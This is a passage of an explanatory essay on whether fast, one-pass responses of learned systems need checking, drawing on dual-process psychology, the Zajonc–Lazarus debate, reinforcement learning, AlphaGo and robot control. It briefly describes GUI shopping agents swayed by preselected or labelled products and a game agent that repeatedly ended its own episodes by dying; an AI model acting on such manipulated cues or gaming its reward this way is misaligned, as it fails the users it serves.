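# Do the Fast, Preference-Like Responses of Learned Systems Need Checking Before They Guide Action?

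## What is a fast response, and what would it mean to check it?

A trained neural network can answer a question in one step, running its computation once on the input to produce a choice or a rating. It can also produce intermediate steps before it answers, most often written reasoning. The one-step answer takes less time and computation, and it somewhat resembles how people like or dislike something on sight. Software acts on such answers when, for example, it filters spam or picks the next tool for an AI agent to use. Psychologists asked when people's quick answers need checking long before engineers asked the same question about machines.

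### An agent in a grocery shop

Researchers at Paderborn University adapted a simulated online grocery shop from an experiment with human shoppers. An agent, a program that operates the website by itself, has to buy one of two products in each of six categories: tomatoes, bananas, bread, coffee beans, milk and pasta. After the sixth choice, the agent reaches a summary page, where it can still revise its selection before confirming the purchase.

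In *Nudging Decision Models*, Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues (2026) gave the job to decision models, which return a probability for each option on a list and write no text. At each step, the browser sends the model the page text, past actions and clickable elements. Suppose the model puts 0.6 on the left-hand tomatoes, 0.3 on the right-hand ones and 0.1 on everything else. The software clicks the option with the highest probability, and the agent moves on to the bananas. Choosing what to click takes one forward pass (one run of an input through the network to an output), or at most a few. The click is a fast response, meaning a choice, rating or action that a trained system produces in one or a few passes, with no intermediate reasoning steps.

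In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) tested large language models, which produce text piece by piece, in an earlier version of the shop. They ran each model with its reasoning either switched off or set high. With reasoning off, the model outputs its next action directly, whereas with reasoning on, it first writes a chain of thought, and every piece of that text becomes input for the pieces after it. It might compare the two product descriptions and take into account that the meal is tomorrow before clicking. Deliberation means this kind of computation, in several steps before a choice is settled.

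A check examines a fast response and can change or stop it before it has consequences. An agent that compares the tomatoes from scratch and then clicks is deliberating but not checking, because it has no earlier answer to examine. On the summary page, it could check its choice by looking again at the tomatoes it picked, asking whether they suit the meal, and swapping them if they don't. But if it would have pressed "confirm" regardless of what it wrote beforehand, it hasn't checked its choice, however much it wrote.

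### Policy, reward and value

The agent's policy is the learned rule that takes it from a page to a click. Training, not a programmer, produced that rule, often using a reward, a number that scores what the system did. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a simple case, a maze that Han and colleagues built for a small language model. Some tiles carried a positive reward ("gold"), others a negative one ("mold"), and every path tile carried a small penalty. Training by trial and error made the moves that led to gold more likely.

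A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or an action will bring. Suppose stepping on gold gives a reward of 1 and stepping on a path tile subtracts 0.01. From a square where the policy crosses two path tiles and then steps on gold, the value is 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. A trained network can estimate this value in one forward pass, without tracing the route. So a fast response can be a choice, which comes from a policy, or a rating, which comes from something like a value function. Either can be wrong if training never covered the square.

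### What a stated probability is worth

The 0.6 that the model put on the left-hand tomatoes is useful only if such probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The usual test, described in Roitman's (2026) practitioner's handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, is to collect every case in which a model put 70% on an outcome and count how often the outcome occurred. If the model is calibrated, the answer is about 70 times in 100. A model that puts 90% on outcomes that occur 60% of the time is overconfident, and people who rely on it act when they should have paused. If it puts 60% on outcomes that occur 90% of the time, they hesitate unnecessarily.

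A system can be well calibrated and still not show a user which answers to check. In Roitman's example, 600 of 1,000 emails are spam. A filter that gives every email a 60% chance of being spam is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting. Another filter gives a 95% chance to 500 emails, of which 400 are spam, and a 5% chance to the other 500, of which 200 are spam. This filter sorts the mail to some extent, but it assigns 95% confidence to every classification, so its confidence doesn't help a user find the 100 errors in the first group or the 200 in the second.

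Suppose, for comparison, that a filter gives 400 emails a 95% chance of being spam, and about 380 of them are. It gives another 400 a 20% chance, and about 80 of those are spam. Its "spam" verdicts, at 95% confidence, therefore contain about 20 errors, while its "not spam" verdicts, at 80% confidence, contain about 80. This filter has some sensitivity, which means that its confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones. A gate, the rule that decides whether a system acts on a fast response or checks it first, can use this to find mistakes. If it sent only the less confident group to be checked, it would expose about 80 of the 100 errors. Sensitivity is different from calibration, which means that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

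### Preference-like and affect-like

To say that the agent prefers the left-hand tomatoes may claim more than anyone has observed. Behaviour is "preference-like" when the system picks some things over others regularly enough for an observer to predict its choices. An "affect-like" evaluation is an internal signal that marks something as good or bad for the system and influences what the system does. Both terms leave open whether the system feels anything.

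Williams defines functional valenced states in the same way. Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience, and states count as functionally valenced if they have the causal role of such experiences, "whether or not they are consciously experienced". He also warns that researchers easily mistake related things, such as preferences, judgements of value and role-play, for valence. A system can rank one activity above another without being in any state that works like pleasure.

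In the best-known work of this kind, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 which of two activities, A or B, it would prefer. They read the answer from the scores the model gave to the two letters, which makes it a fast response in the strict sense. Strengthening the model's internal representation of "blissful" while it processed an activity raised its preference for that activity, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it. They use the term "functional emotions" and stress that it does not imply subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that even the functional claim is only partly justified, because the representations alter the model's output without the wider reorganisation of attention, decision speed and motivation that emotion causes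 in living things. This objection does not apply to the weaker term "affect-like", which requires only a signal that marks good or bad and has effects.

Appraisal is working out what a situation means for one's goals. It can be quick or slow, and psychologists have long disputed whether a feeling of liking can arise before any appraisal.

### Fast and slow in people

Much of the language in this field comes from dual-process theories in psychology, which divide thinking into intuitive and reflective kinds. Makers of decision models often draw on these theories to sell their products as "System One models". In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) present a more modest version than the popular one. They dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2", which suggest two distinct systems in the brain, and returned to the terms Type 1 and Type 2 processes.

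Evans and Stanovich define a Type 1 process as autonomous, meaning that it runs when its trigger appears, and as making little or no demand on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and involve cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation apart from one's picture of the real one. People need this ability to ask "what would happen if?" Type 1 processes tend to be fast and Type 2 processes slow, but speed is not a defining feature, and Evans and Stanovich consider it a fallacy to infer a process's type from its speed. The speed of a neural network's response therefore does not show that the response is a Type 1 process.

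Evans and Stanovich hold a "default-interventionist" view, in which Type 1 processing supplies an intuitive answer and Type 2 processing "may or may not intervene". Part of their evidence comes from experiments in which people judged whether the conclusions of syllogisms followed. In one example, the premises were "No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive", and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. This conclusion does not follow, but it is believable, and people accepted arguments of this type 71% of the time. They accepted equally invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions 10% of the time. Time pressure, or a second task that occupies working memory, makes people rely more on belief and less on logic. If these conditions merely made the task harder, one would expect more random guessing instead.

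Intervention is unreliable. People who feel confident in a first answer spend less time rethinking it, and Evans and Stanovich note that this holds even on tasks where confidence is unrelated to accuracy. The reflective answer is also not always better. Type 1 processing does well in what they call a benign environment, which has familiar and useful cues. An environment is hostile when it lacks such cues or when someone else arranges the cues for their own advantage, as in their example of supermarket floor design. The Paderborn shop has a mild version of this. In some runs one tomato of each pair is already selected when the page opens, and in others it carries a label about customer satisfaction.

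Masatlioglu and Vu (2025), in *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking*, put the interplay into a formula. The probability of choosing option x is

P(x) = (1 − α) · w(x) / (sum of all w) + α · [1 if x is the best option, otherwise 0]

Here w is how attractive each option is at first sight, and α is the probability that deliberation controls the choice. If the left-hand tomatoes have attractiveness 3 and the right-hand ones 1, deliberation favours the right-hand ones, and α is 0.4, then the left-hand tomatoes are chosen with probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and the right-hand ones with probability 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.55. Masatlioglu and Vu intend the formula to cover both the default-interventionist view and its rival, in which the two kinds of thinking run side by side and compete. The same choice frequencies can therefore come from deliberation that examined the first answer or from deliberation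 that ignored it, so we cannot tell from the frequencies alone whether the first answer was checked.

Dual-process theory has many critics, and one commentary, *Only One?* (2013), finds the default-interventionist model hardly different from a single-process theory. Halimeh and colleagues apply the theory to language models only to describe behaviour, and make no claim about the underlying computation. They also note that people shift between quick and careful thinking as the situation demands, whereas training and a configuration setting largely fix in advance how much a language model reasons. A doubtful first answer from a language model will therefore not necessarily trigger a check.

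### Four ways to check

An agent can check a choice by predicting its outcome. Before buying tomatoes, for example, it can ask whether they will be ripe tomorrow and whether they will suit the dish. This is closest to the "what if" reasoning that Evans and Stanovich assign to Type 2 processes. The check is only as good as the prediction, and a wrong prediction can lead the agent to reject a good choice.

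Comparing the response with a stated goal or rule requires no forecast. In a familiar puzzle that Halimeh and colleagues cite, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. Many people and early language models answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Adding the prices shows the mistake, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In the shop, the rule "exactly one product per category" is just as easy to test. But this kind of check can't assess anything the rules don't cover, and the shopper's instructions set no price limit and name no dish.

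A second evaluator, such as another model that scores the first one's choice, can fill some of that gap. Kaltenpoth and colleagues observe that decision models already do this sort of work inside larger systems, where they mostly judge, score and rank. If the evaluator also answers in one pass, the check consists of two fast responses and a rule for handling disagreements. It helps to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and models that learned from similar data may well make the same ones.

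Asking a person can supply knowledge that the agent lacks, such as what the shopper is having for dinner, but it loses much of the time that the fast response saved. It also works as a check only if the person examines the response, and Halimeh and colleagues cite evidence that users increasingly rely on agents' output with little verification.

Any of these checks can lower accuracy as well as raise it. A check's correction rate, c, is the share of wrong first responses that it fixes, and its corruption rate, s, is the share of right ones that it makes wrong. If the first response is right with probability a, accuracy after the check is a(1 − s) + (1 − a)c, so the check improves accuracy only when (1 − a)c is larger than a·s. Suppose 80 of 100 first responses are right. A check that fixes half of the errors and corrupts 5% of the right answers gains 10 and loses 4, for a total of 86. If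 it corrupts 15% instead, the total is 78, which is worse than not checking. A check that helps an inaccurate system can also make a more accurate one worse. When the first response is right 95% of the time, the correction rate has to be more than 19 times the corruption rate for checking every response to improve accuracy.

### Accurate, useful, or the system's own?

People who ask whether a fast response is "good" may mean different things. They may want to know whether it is accurate, which requires a fact to compare it with. There is a right answer when the agent has to decide whether an email is spam or pick the tomatoes with the highest customer satisfaction, so calibration and correction rates apply easily.

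An accurate response may still fail to serve the intended goal. The agent may correctly find the best-rated tomatoes when the shopper wanted the cheapest, and no improvement in accuracy would fix that. A response may also serve the goal by luck, as when the agent chooses a product only because it was preselected and it happens to be what the shopper needs.

It is also unclear whether the choice expresses a preference of the system's own. The shop's instructions complicate this by asking the agent to "select your preferred product" for a meal that somebody else is planning. A model with a lasting taste for one brand of milk might choose that brand every time, against the shopper's interest, but consistency alone would not prove that the taste was the model's. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the assistant that users talk to as something like a character that the model writes, and they find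 that the model's emotion representations do not by themselves track any one individual. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) infers that a model can represent fear and attribute it to a person in a story or to the user. The same could be true of liking, so a check that confirms the choice as accurate and useful would not show whose preference it expresses.

The shop experiments were not designed to settle it either. In runs with a preselected or labelled product, the shop promotes one item of each pair in half the runs and the other item in the rest, so that any preference for a particular product cancels out. This isolates the web page's influence, which the researchers wanted to measure, but it means that their averages cannot show whether an agent preferred some tomatoes to others.

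## Can an evaluation come before any inference?

In *Feeling and Thinking: Preferences Need No Inferences* (1980), Robert Zajonc argued that liking or disliking is often a person's first reaction to an object, and that it can arise from very little information about it. Most psychologists in the 1970s had assumed that people have to know something about a thing before they can like it. On their view, a shopper first notices that the tomatoes are red and firm, then gives each feature a value and combines the values into an overall liking.

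Zajonc argued that people can like or fear something before they know precisely what it is, just as a rabbit has to run before it knows that the movement nearby is a snake. He also made a bolder claim, that feeling and thinking belong to separate and partly independent systems. He limited his argument to preferences, the reactions that make people approach or avoid things, and set aside emotions such as anger, guilt and shame. By the end of the paper, he conceded that his language had been stronger than the evidence justified.

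### Liking shapes without recognising them

Zajonc's best evidence came from the mere exposure effect, in which repeated encounters with something are enough to make people like it more. An old explanation was that people recognise the thing and enjoy the feeling of familiarity. If so, the effect should disappear when they can't recognise it.

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc tested this by showing people random polygons for one millisecond each. They then showed them pairs of one old and one new polygon, and asked which they liked better and which they had seen before. People correctly identified the old polygon 48% of the time, no better than guessing, but preferred it 60% of the time. Of the 24 participants, 16 preferred the old polygons, while only 5 recognised them at better than chance.

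That is a small effect in a small group, but other methods gave similar results. In an earlier pair of experiments, Wilson (the same person as Kunst-Wilson) played random melodies into one ear while people followed a story in the other. They later recognized the melodies with only 59% accuracy in one experiment and 53% in the other. Even so, they rated their liking for the melodies they had heard at 4.12 and 3.66 on average, against 3.30 and 3.03 for new ones. Moreland and Zajonc showed people Japanese characters up to 27 times. Even among the characters people thought were new, liking rose with the actual number of exposures, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.50.

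These experiments are good evidence that liking doesn't depend on conscious recognition. They don't show that liking needs no processing, and Zajonc accepted that some discrimination, "however primitive or minimal", must have taken place. A person whose visual system couldn't tell one polygon from another would have had no basis for preferring either.

Zajonc speculated that a judgement of good or bad could arrive before recognition because it needs less information, since it is often a choice between two categories and many cues can bear on it in parallel. Combining cues can also make the judgement more reliable than any one of them. If nine independent cues each point the right way 60% of the time, a majority of them will be right about 73% of the time. He thought recognition lacks this advantage because fewer of its cues can substitute for one another.

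People were also surer of their likings than of their memories. On a scale from "guess" to "sure", confidence averaged 2.29 for liking and 1.60 for recognition. This might be because nobody can be wrong about what they like, so Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc told another group that art critics had rated the polygons for aesthetic value, and asked which of two shapes merely felt more familiar. The gap narrowed to 2.41 against 2.01. A rule that exempted confident responses from checking would therefore exempt more likings than memories, although confidence in a liking may reflect little more than how strongly a person feels it.

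Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*, tried a more direct test. They flashed a smiling or scowling face for 4 milliseconds, replaced it with a Chinese character, and asked people to rate the character from 1 to 5. Ratings averaged 3.46 after a smile, 2.70 after a scowl, and 3.06 when no face came first. People did no better than chance when asked afterwards to pick the flashed face from a pair. But both faces in the pair wore the same expression, so people might still have been able to tell a smile from a scowl.

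When the face stayed on screen for a full second, its effect on the ratings disappeared. Murphy and Zajonc argue that a feeling spreads easily to whatever comes next when a person can't identify its source, but that later thinking can dilute the feeling when its source is plain. People who saw the face clearly had also been told to rate only the character, which gave them a reason to discount the face. Under either explanation, people could correct for an influence only if they noticed it.

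### What counts as cognition

Richard Lazarus, a psychologist at Berkeley, replied in 1982 and again in 1984. He argued that emotion always requires appraisal, because a person has to register that an event matters to their well-being before they can be afraid of it or pleased by it. But he allowed that appraisal could be fast, automatic and unconscious. This made his position hard to refute with experiments like the polygon experiment, because a reaction that was quick, or that people couldn't explain, could still have involved appraisal.

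Much of the disagreement was about what counts as "cognitive". As Murphy and Zajonc point out, Lazarus included purely sensory processes, while others reserve the term for symbolic processes that transform a sensory input. Both sides could agree that a participant's visual system registered something about a polygon in that one millisecond. Under Lazarus's definition, the preference therefore followed cognition, but under the narrower definition it didn't, and further measurements of the participants wouldn't change either conclusion.

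Some of the dispute was about facts, though. The theory that exposure works through conscious recognition led to a prediction that failed, however one defines cognition. The two men were also partly talking about different things. Zajonc's evidence concerned slight preferences for one polygon over another, which may need no appraisal, while guilt surely does, because it involves a judgement about who did what to whom.

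Zajonc later called his 1980 paper "rather speculative" and said that no single finding in it could settle the argument. Later researchers accepted his point about speed more readily than his idea of separate systems. Some appraisal theorists proposed that people have both a fast, memory-based appraisal and a slow, reasoned one. *Seeing Through Feeling*, a 2026 review of vision and emotion, describes the two as integrated in shared brain networks and continuously influencing each other. It also draws on a theory in which the brain infers what an emotion is from bodily signals, context and past experience. In that theory, "inference" includes quick, unconscious prediction, so a preference could depend on such inference without the conscious weighing of features that Zajonc argued against.

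### Quick appraisal of a changing picture

Anyone who builds a computer model of emotion has to say what appraisal consists of. In *EMA*, Marsella and Gratch (2009) describe a program of the same name (short for "emotion and adaptation") in which appraisal is always fast. They argue that theorists who separate fast and slow appraisals confuse appraisal with inference. In their model, perception and reasoning build a picture of the agent's situation, which may take time. A fixed set of simple rules then appraises everything in the picture at once, and again whenever the picture changes.

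The picture contains past events, present facts and possible futures, with probabilities for what may happen and utilities for how much the agent wants or dislikes it. For each item that matters to the agent, the rules compute, among other things, how desirable, likely and expected it is, who caused it, and whether the agent can control it. A pattern of these values gets an emotion label. For example, an undesirable outcome that may happen produces fear, and one that has certainly happened produces sadness.

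Marsella and Gratch illustrate the model with an accident in their laboratory. They were filming two actors when a pigeon flew in through the window. In 2.6 seconds, one actor went from raising her eyebrows to brandishing an umbrella to smiling and showing concern for the bird. An agent in her place might go through the following steps. The probabilities are Marsella and Gratch's examples.

The agent first registers a sudden noise and movement that it had not predicted, so expectedness is low and the label is surprise. It then uses perception and reasoning to add a possible attack to its picture of the situation. If the bird has a 50% chance of attacking, and an attack has a 50% chance of injuring the agent, the chance of injury is 25%. Injury is undesirable and uncertain, which produces fear. As long as the agent sees no way to prevent the injury, the rules favour avoidance, such as stepping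 back.

Next, planning adds the umbrella as an option. Hitting the bird with it has an 80% chance of stopping the bird, which would cut the chance of injury from 25% to 5%. The bird's approach is unwelcome, the bird caused it, and the agent can now do something about it, so the same rules label the approach with anger. The possible injury still produces fear. Because the agent has some control over the outcome, the rules favour action over retreat, and the agent raises the umbrella. If the agent then sees that the bird is only trying to get out, it no longer expects an attack, and its fear and anger end.

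The rules stayed the same throughout. The responses changed because the agent noticed the bird, thought of the umbrella, and learned what the bird was doing. In this model, reasoning can therefore correct a fast evaluation without examining it, by improving the beliefs behind it.

Reflection doesn't always improve the first evaluation. EMA also includes coping strategies, some of which change the agent's beliefs or desires instead of the world. If the agent has no umbrella, wishful thinking may lower its estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to 20%, and so its estimate of the chance of injury to 10%. The fear eases, though the agent has learned nothing new about the bird. Someone who looked only at the second evaluation might think that reflection had corrected the first.

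The pigeon example illustrates the model but hardly tests it. Marsella and Gratch acknowledge that two rival theories can also account for the actor's reactions, and that a model with several interacting processes can fit almost any sequence if suitably adjusted. The appraisal rules also don't explain mere exposure, because they apply only to things that have utility for someone or that affect something else that does, and a random polygon has neither property.

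### One pass through a network

A trained network makes the old argument more concrete, because engineers can trace every operation between its input and its output. The value function from the maze, for example, rates a square at 0.98 in a single pass, without first concluding that "this is the square near the gold" and then working out what the square is worth. If inference means a series of steps in which each conclusion feeds the next, this evaluation involves no inference. Researchers call learning "model-free" when a system learns values directly, without a model of what its actions lead to.

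But the number depends on a good deal of processing. Each layer of the network turns its input into features, which are patterns that training made useful, and the network computes the value from them. An untrained network with the same layers would also return a number, but a meaningless one. So the network supports Zajonc's modest claim that an evaluation doesn't require explicit recognition or reasoning first. It equally supports Lazarus's view that an evaluation depends on some processing of what is there. The value function resembles the fast, unconscious appraisal he described, because it estimates what a situation means for a goal, although here the goal came from whoever set the reward.

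Zajonc distinguished two kinds of unconscious response. Some, he thought, involve feeling without any cognition, while others come from highly practised sequences of thought that have collapsed into larger units, so that the original steps no longer show. He wanted to explain first reactions to completely new objects, and warned that reactions to familiar ones might have become automatic through repetition. A network's fast evaluation is closer to the practised kind because it rests on a long history of training, although the network may never have gone through the explicit steps that a practised person once did. The comparison suggests that the quality of a fast evaluation depends heavily on the experience behind it.

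### Predicting feelings from networks that have none

Along with his bolder claim about separate systems, Zajonc suggested that the features people use to recognise and sort things might be no use for evaluating them, and that liking relies on vaguer features of its own, which he called "preferenda". He admitted that he couldn't be very specific about what they were.

*The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to this with 180 image-processing networks. Most had learned only visual tasks, such as naming the object in a photograph, and nobody had trained them to predict feelings. The study used 900 photographs that hundreds of people had rated for valence (how pleasant they were), arousal (how stirring) and beauty, and a second set of more than 500 images rated for beauty alone.

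They left each network unchanged, recorded its features for every image, and fitted a weighted sum of those features to the average human ratings. With only two features, the predicted rating might be 3 + 2 × (amount of open sky) − 4 × (amount of decay). The real features number in the thousands and rarely have such clear meanings. To test the formula, they fitted it to all the images but one, predicted the rating of the one left out, and repeated this for every image.

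They report the results as a share of "explainable" variance, which allows for the noise in even the average human ratings. For valence, the predictions of the average object-recognition network had a correlation of 0.663 with the ratings. Squaring this gives 0.44, and dividing by the square of the ratings' reliability of 0.992 gives about 45%. The shares were 51% for arousal, and 57% and 61% for beauty in the two sets of images. The overall average was 53.5%, and the best purely visual network reached 72.9%. So the subtitle's claim that such machines explain "a majority of variance" holds overall, but the average network explained less than half for valence, the rating closest to simple liking.

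Training made most of the difference. Every trained object-recognition network did better than an untrained copy of itself, and the most useful features came from the deepest layers, where a network has processed the image most. Networks trained on images without category labels did as well as those trained with labels, averaging 0.688 against 0.685. This suggests that the features needn't come from explicit training on categories, although Conwell and colleagues note that networks trained without labels may well learn the categories implicitly.

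These results count against preferenda as a wholly separate set of features. The features that let a network tell a beach from a rubbish tip are also good predictors of which of the two people will like. But Zajonc thought that preferenda depended partly on the person's internal state, and averaging over hundreds of people removes most of that. When Conwell and colleagues predicted individual people's ratings instead, the average correlation dropped to between 0.38 and 0.43, or roughly 15% to 18% of the variance, with no adjustment for noise. Zajonc had complained in 1980 that theories based on cognition rarely predicted more than 20% of the variance in people's preferences. Something that the image features miss could therefore still explain much of individual taste.

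In the larger set, the predictions also correlated less strongly with the ratings for pictures of people (0.61 on average) than for landscapes (0.76). *Valence of the scene context, not the people in the scene*, a conference poster by Yargholi, Mertens and colleagues (2025), reports that visual networks capture how pleasant a setting is but not the valence of the people in it. Such a system may therefore rate a cheerful room as pleasant even when the person in it is in distress.

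A formula fitted to one kind of picture may not work on another, either. When the researchers fitted a formula to beauty ratings of landscapes in one set and tested it on landscapes in the other, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.47. A formula fitted to faces had an average correlation of 0.055 with the beauty ratings in the larger set. It would still have returned a rating for every picture, and nobody could have told from a rating alone that the formula had become almost useless.

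The networks also didn't evaluate anything themselves. Their features contained information about what people tend to like, but the formula that turned this information into a rating came from human judgements, and the rating had no effect on what the network did. So these ratings weren't affect-like evaluations. The maze agent's value function comes closer if the agent uses it to choose its moves.

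## Which parts of a learned system are fast and which are slow?

An agent in a maze can choose its next move by comparing values stored in its network during training, or by first working out where each move would lead. Many researchers treat these two methods as the machine counterparts of intuition and reflection. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* matches the fast, automatic system of dual-process theory with "model-free" learning, which stores values, and the slow, deliberative system with "model-based" learning, which calculates values from a model of the environment. Engineers have drawn similar comparisons for game-playing programs, language models and robots. These systems divide the work differently, though, and some parts that their makers call slow do not deliberate.

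### Stored values and calculated values

A model-free agent stores a value, the number Q(s, a), for each action a in each situation s. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, give the rule for a popular method called Q-learning, in which the agent adjusts the number after each action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action there. The brackets contain the difference between what the action now seems to be worth and what the agent expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves. To choose an action, the agent only has to compare stored values.

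A model-based agent learns T(s, a, s′), the probability that an action leads to a particular situation, and R(s, a, s′), the reward for getting there. It calculates values from these when it needs them:

Q(s, a) = sum over all s′ of T(s, a, s′) · [R(s, a, s′) + max Q(s′, a′)]

Computing the Q on the right requires repeating the calculation for the situations that follow s′, so the work multiplies the further ahead you look. With three actions at every step, looking five steps ahead means comparing 243 sequences, even if every action has only one possible outcome.

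The extra work helps when the value of an outcome changes. Suppose a rat can turn left to reach a lever that delivers food pellets, worth 1, or right to reach sugar water, worth 0.4. After long training, its stored values are 1 for turning left, 1 for pressing the lever and 0.4 for turning right. An experimenter then makes the rat ill after it eats the pellets somewhere else, so the pellets are now worth −1. If the rat plans, it puts the new reward into the second formula, finds that turning left is worth −1, and turns right. If it relies on stored values, it turns left, because nothing has changed them.

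One bad pellet won't correct this. With α at 0.5, the first one lowers the value of pressing the lever from 1 to 0. But the value of turning left stays at 1, because the rat updated it at the junction, before reaching the lever. On the second trip the value of turning left falls to 0.5, still above 0.4. On the third it falls to 0, and the rat doesn't turn right until the fourth. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* traces such inefficiency partly to the information that model-free learning discards. The rat's stored value of 1 contains no record that it came from pellets.

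Psychologists use this kind of "devaluation" to tell planning from habit. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, review experiments in which animals stopped working for a spoiled food after moderate training, but kept working for it after extensive training. The experimenters withheld the food during the test, so the animals couldn't learn from tasting it again. Rats in a maze also pause at junctions and look from one path to the other, but less often after long training. Many researchers take the decline as a sign that planning has given way to habit. *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions* describes a version of the test for people, in which participants are told that some rewards no longer count. Researchers call it a slip of action when participants keep responding for those rewards.

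A neural network can do better than the rat's three stored numbers because it calculates a value from its input. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines an agent in a survival game with a fixed set of achievements. The agent's predicted value fell as it collected achievements, although it had no memory of what it had done. The researchers hypothesize that the network tracks progress through the agent's inventory, which is part of the input. So a learned value can respond at once to a change, provided the change shows in the input and training covered similar cases. A spoiled pellet that looks the same as a good one meets neither condition.

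The same agent sometimes predicted negative values, which the researchers liken to depression, and repeatedly ended its own episodes by dying. If an agent predicts only losses from continuing, ending the episode early has the higher predicted value. After the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying, the agent stopped ending episodes this way and improved on the game's two hardest tasks.

A value may affect behaviour without being present when the agent acts. Fox and Loewenstein (2025) point out in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* that "policy-gradient" methods, which train a policy directly, need values for learning but not for acting. After training, such an agent goes straight from situation to action, so someone checking its choice might find no estimate of how good that choice was.

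### A policy with and without search

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, provided a clear measurement of what search can add to a fast policy. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and returns, in one pass, a probability for every move and an estimate of who will win. Playing the most probable move is a fast response.

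The full program searches before it plays. Starting from the current position, it follows a line of moves, favouring those with good results so far and those that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, it runs the network to estimate who will win. It then updates the average result of every move on the line and starts again. During training, it did this 1,600 times per move, which took about 0.4 seconds. In a match, it plays the move it has explored most.

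With search, AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of 5,185. Without search, its network was rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,130 points below an opponent would win about one game in 200,000.

Later programs played to a high standard without search. In 2024, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, trained a chess network on positions that the search program Stockfish had scored, so its fast choices drew on the results of earlier search. The network rates each legal move without exploring what follows, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people on Lichess.

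A network may also do some looking ahead within a single pass. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues predicted the best move two turns ahead from the internal activity of Leela Chess Zero's network, with 92% accuracy on puzzles with one clearly best line. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) also explores implicit planning by model-free agents. An engineer therefore can't tell how far ahead a network looks just by checking that the program runs no search around it.

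### A direct answer and a chain of thought

Language models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of one, and every token takes a forward pass. A model that answers the bat-and-ball puzzle with one token has run its network once. If it writes 300 tokens of working first, it has run the network 301 times. Roitman writes the probability of a text y, given a prompt x, as a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

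The same network computes every factor with the same weights, and only the input grows. The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out in sequence in a single pass. Once the model has written "the bat costs the ball plus one dollar", later passes can use that result without working it out again.

This case therefore has no separate slow part. People also disagree about whether to call language models fast or slow. Roitman calls them "quintessential System 2 machines" because they write one token at a time. The SOFAI researchers, whose system combines fast and slow problem-solvers, class them as fast because they draw on past experience instead of reasoning systematically.

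*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people work in a similar way. One pattern-completing network produces both intuition, which is an immediate response or a short chain, and deliberation, which is a long chain. "10 cents" is a very probable way to complete the puzzle. The theory also explains why people often sense a conflict even when they give the wrong answer. The network gives substantial probability to two incompatible continuations, perhaps 0.5 to "10 cents" and 0.4 to the start of an equation. Deliberation is then a learned habit for settling such conflicts. The paper offers this theory as another explanation of findings that psychologists have taken as evidence for two systems.

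### Robots with two clocks

Robot makers often separate fast and slow parts because movement and language run on different timescales. A hand closing on a cup has to adjust within hundredths of a second, while the instruction "put the cup on the shelf" can stay the same for the whole task.

In 2025 the chipmaker NVIDIA released GR00T N1, a model for humanoid robots. It has two modules, which NVIDIA calls System 1 and System 2. System 2 is a vision-language model that processes camera images and an instruction about 10 times a second. System 1 combines its output with the positions of the robot's joints and produces movement commands 120 times a second. Helix, from the robot company Figure, has a similar design, with a larger network that runs 7 to 9 times a second and a smaller one that runs 200 times a second. In 2026 Figure added an even faster network for balance, which it named System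 0.

In GR00T N1, System 2 runs the images and the instruction through a network once, then passes its internal features to System 1, which turns random numbers into a burst of 16 movements in four steps. System 2 is slower only because it is larger and runs less often. It doesn't write a plan before the robot moves or check the movements System 1 proposes. Its next output can change the next burst, but by then the robot may already have made a mistake, such as knocking over a cup.

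Some later robots deliberate before they act. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, from September 2025, pairs a model that plans a task with one that controls the robot, and the controlling model can first write out its reasoning in ordinary language. It might write that the cup is full and the robot should move slowly. As with the shopping agent, this reasoning is a check only if it can change what the robot was about to do.

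### SOFAI on a grid

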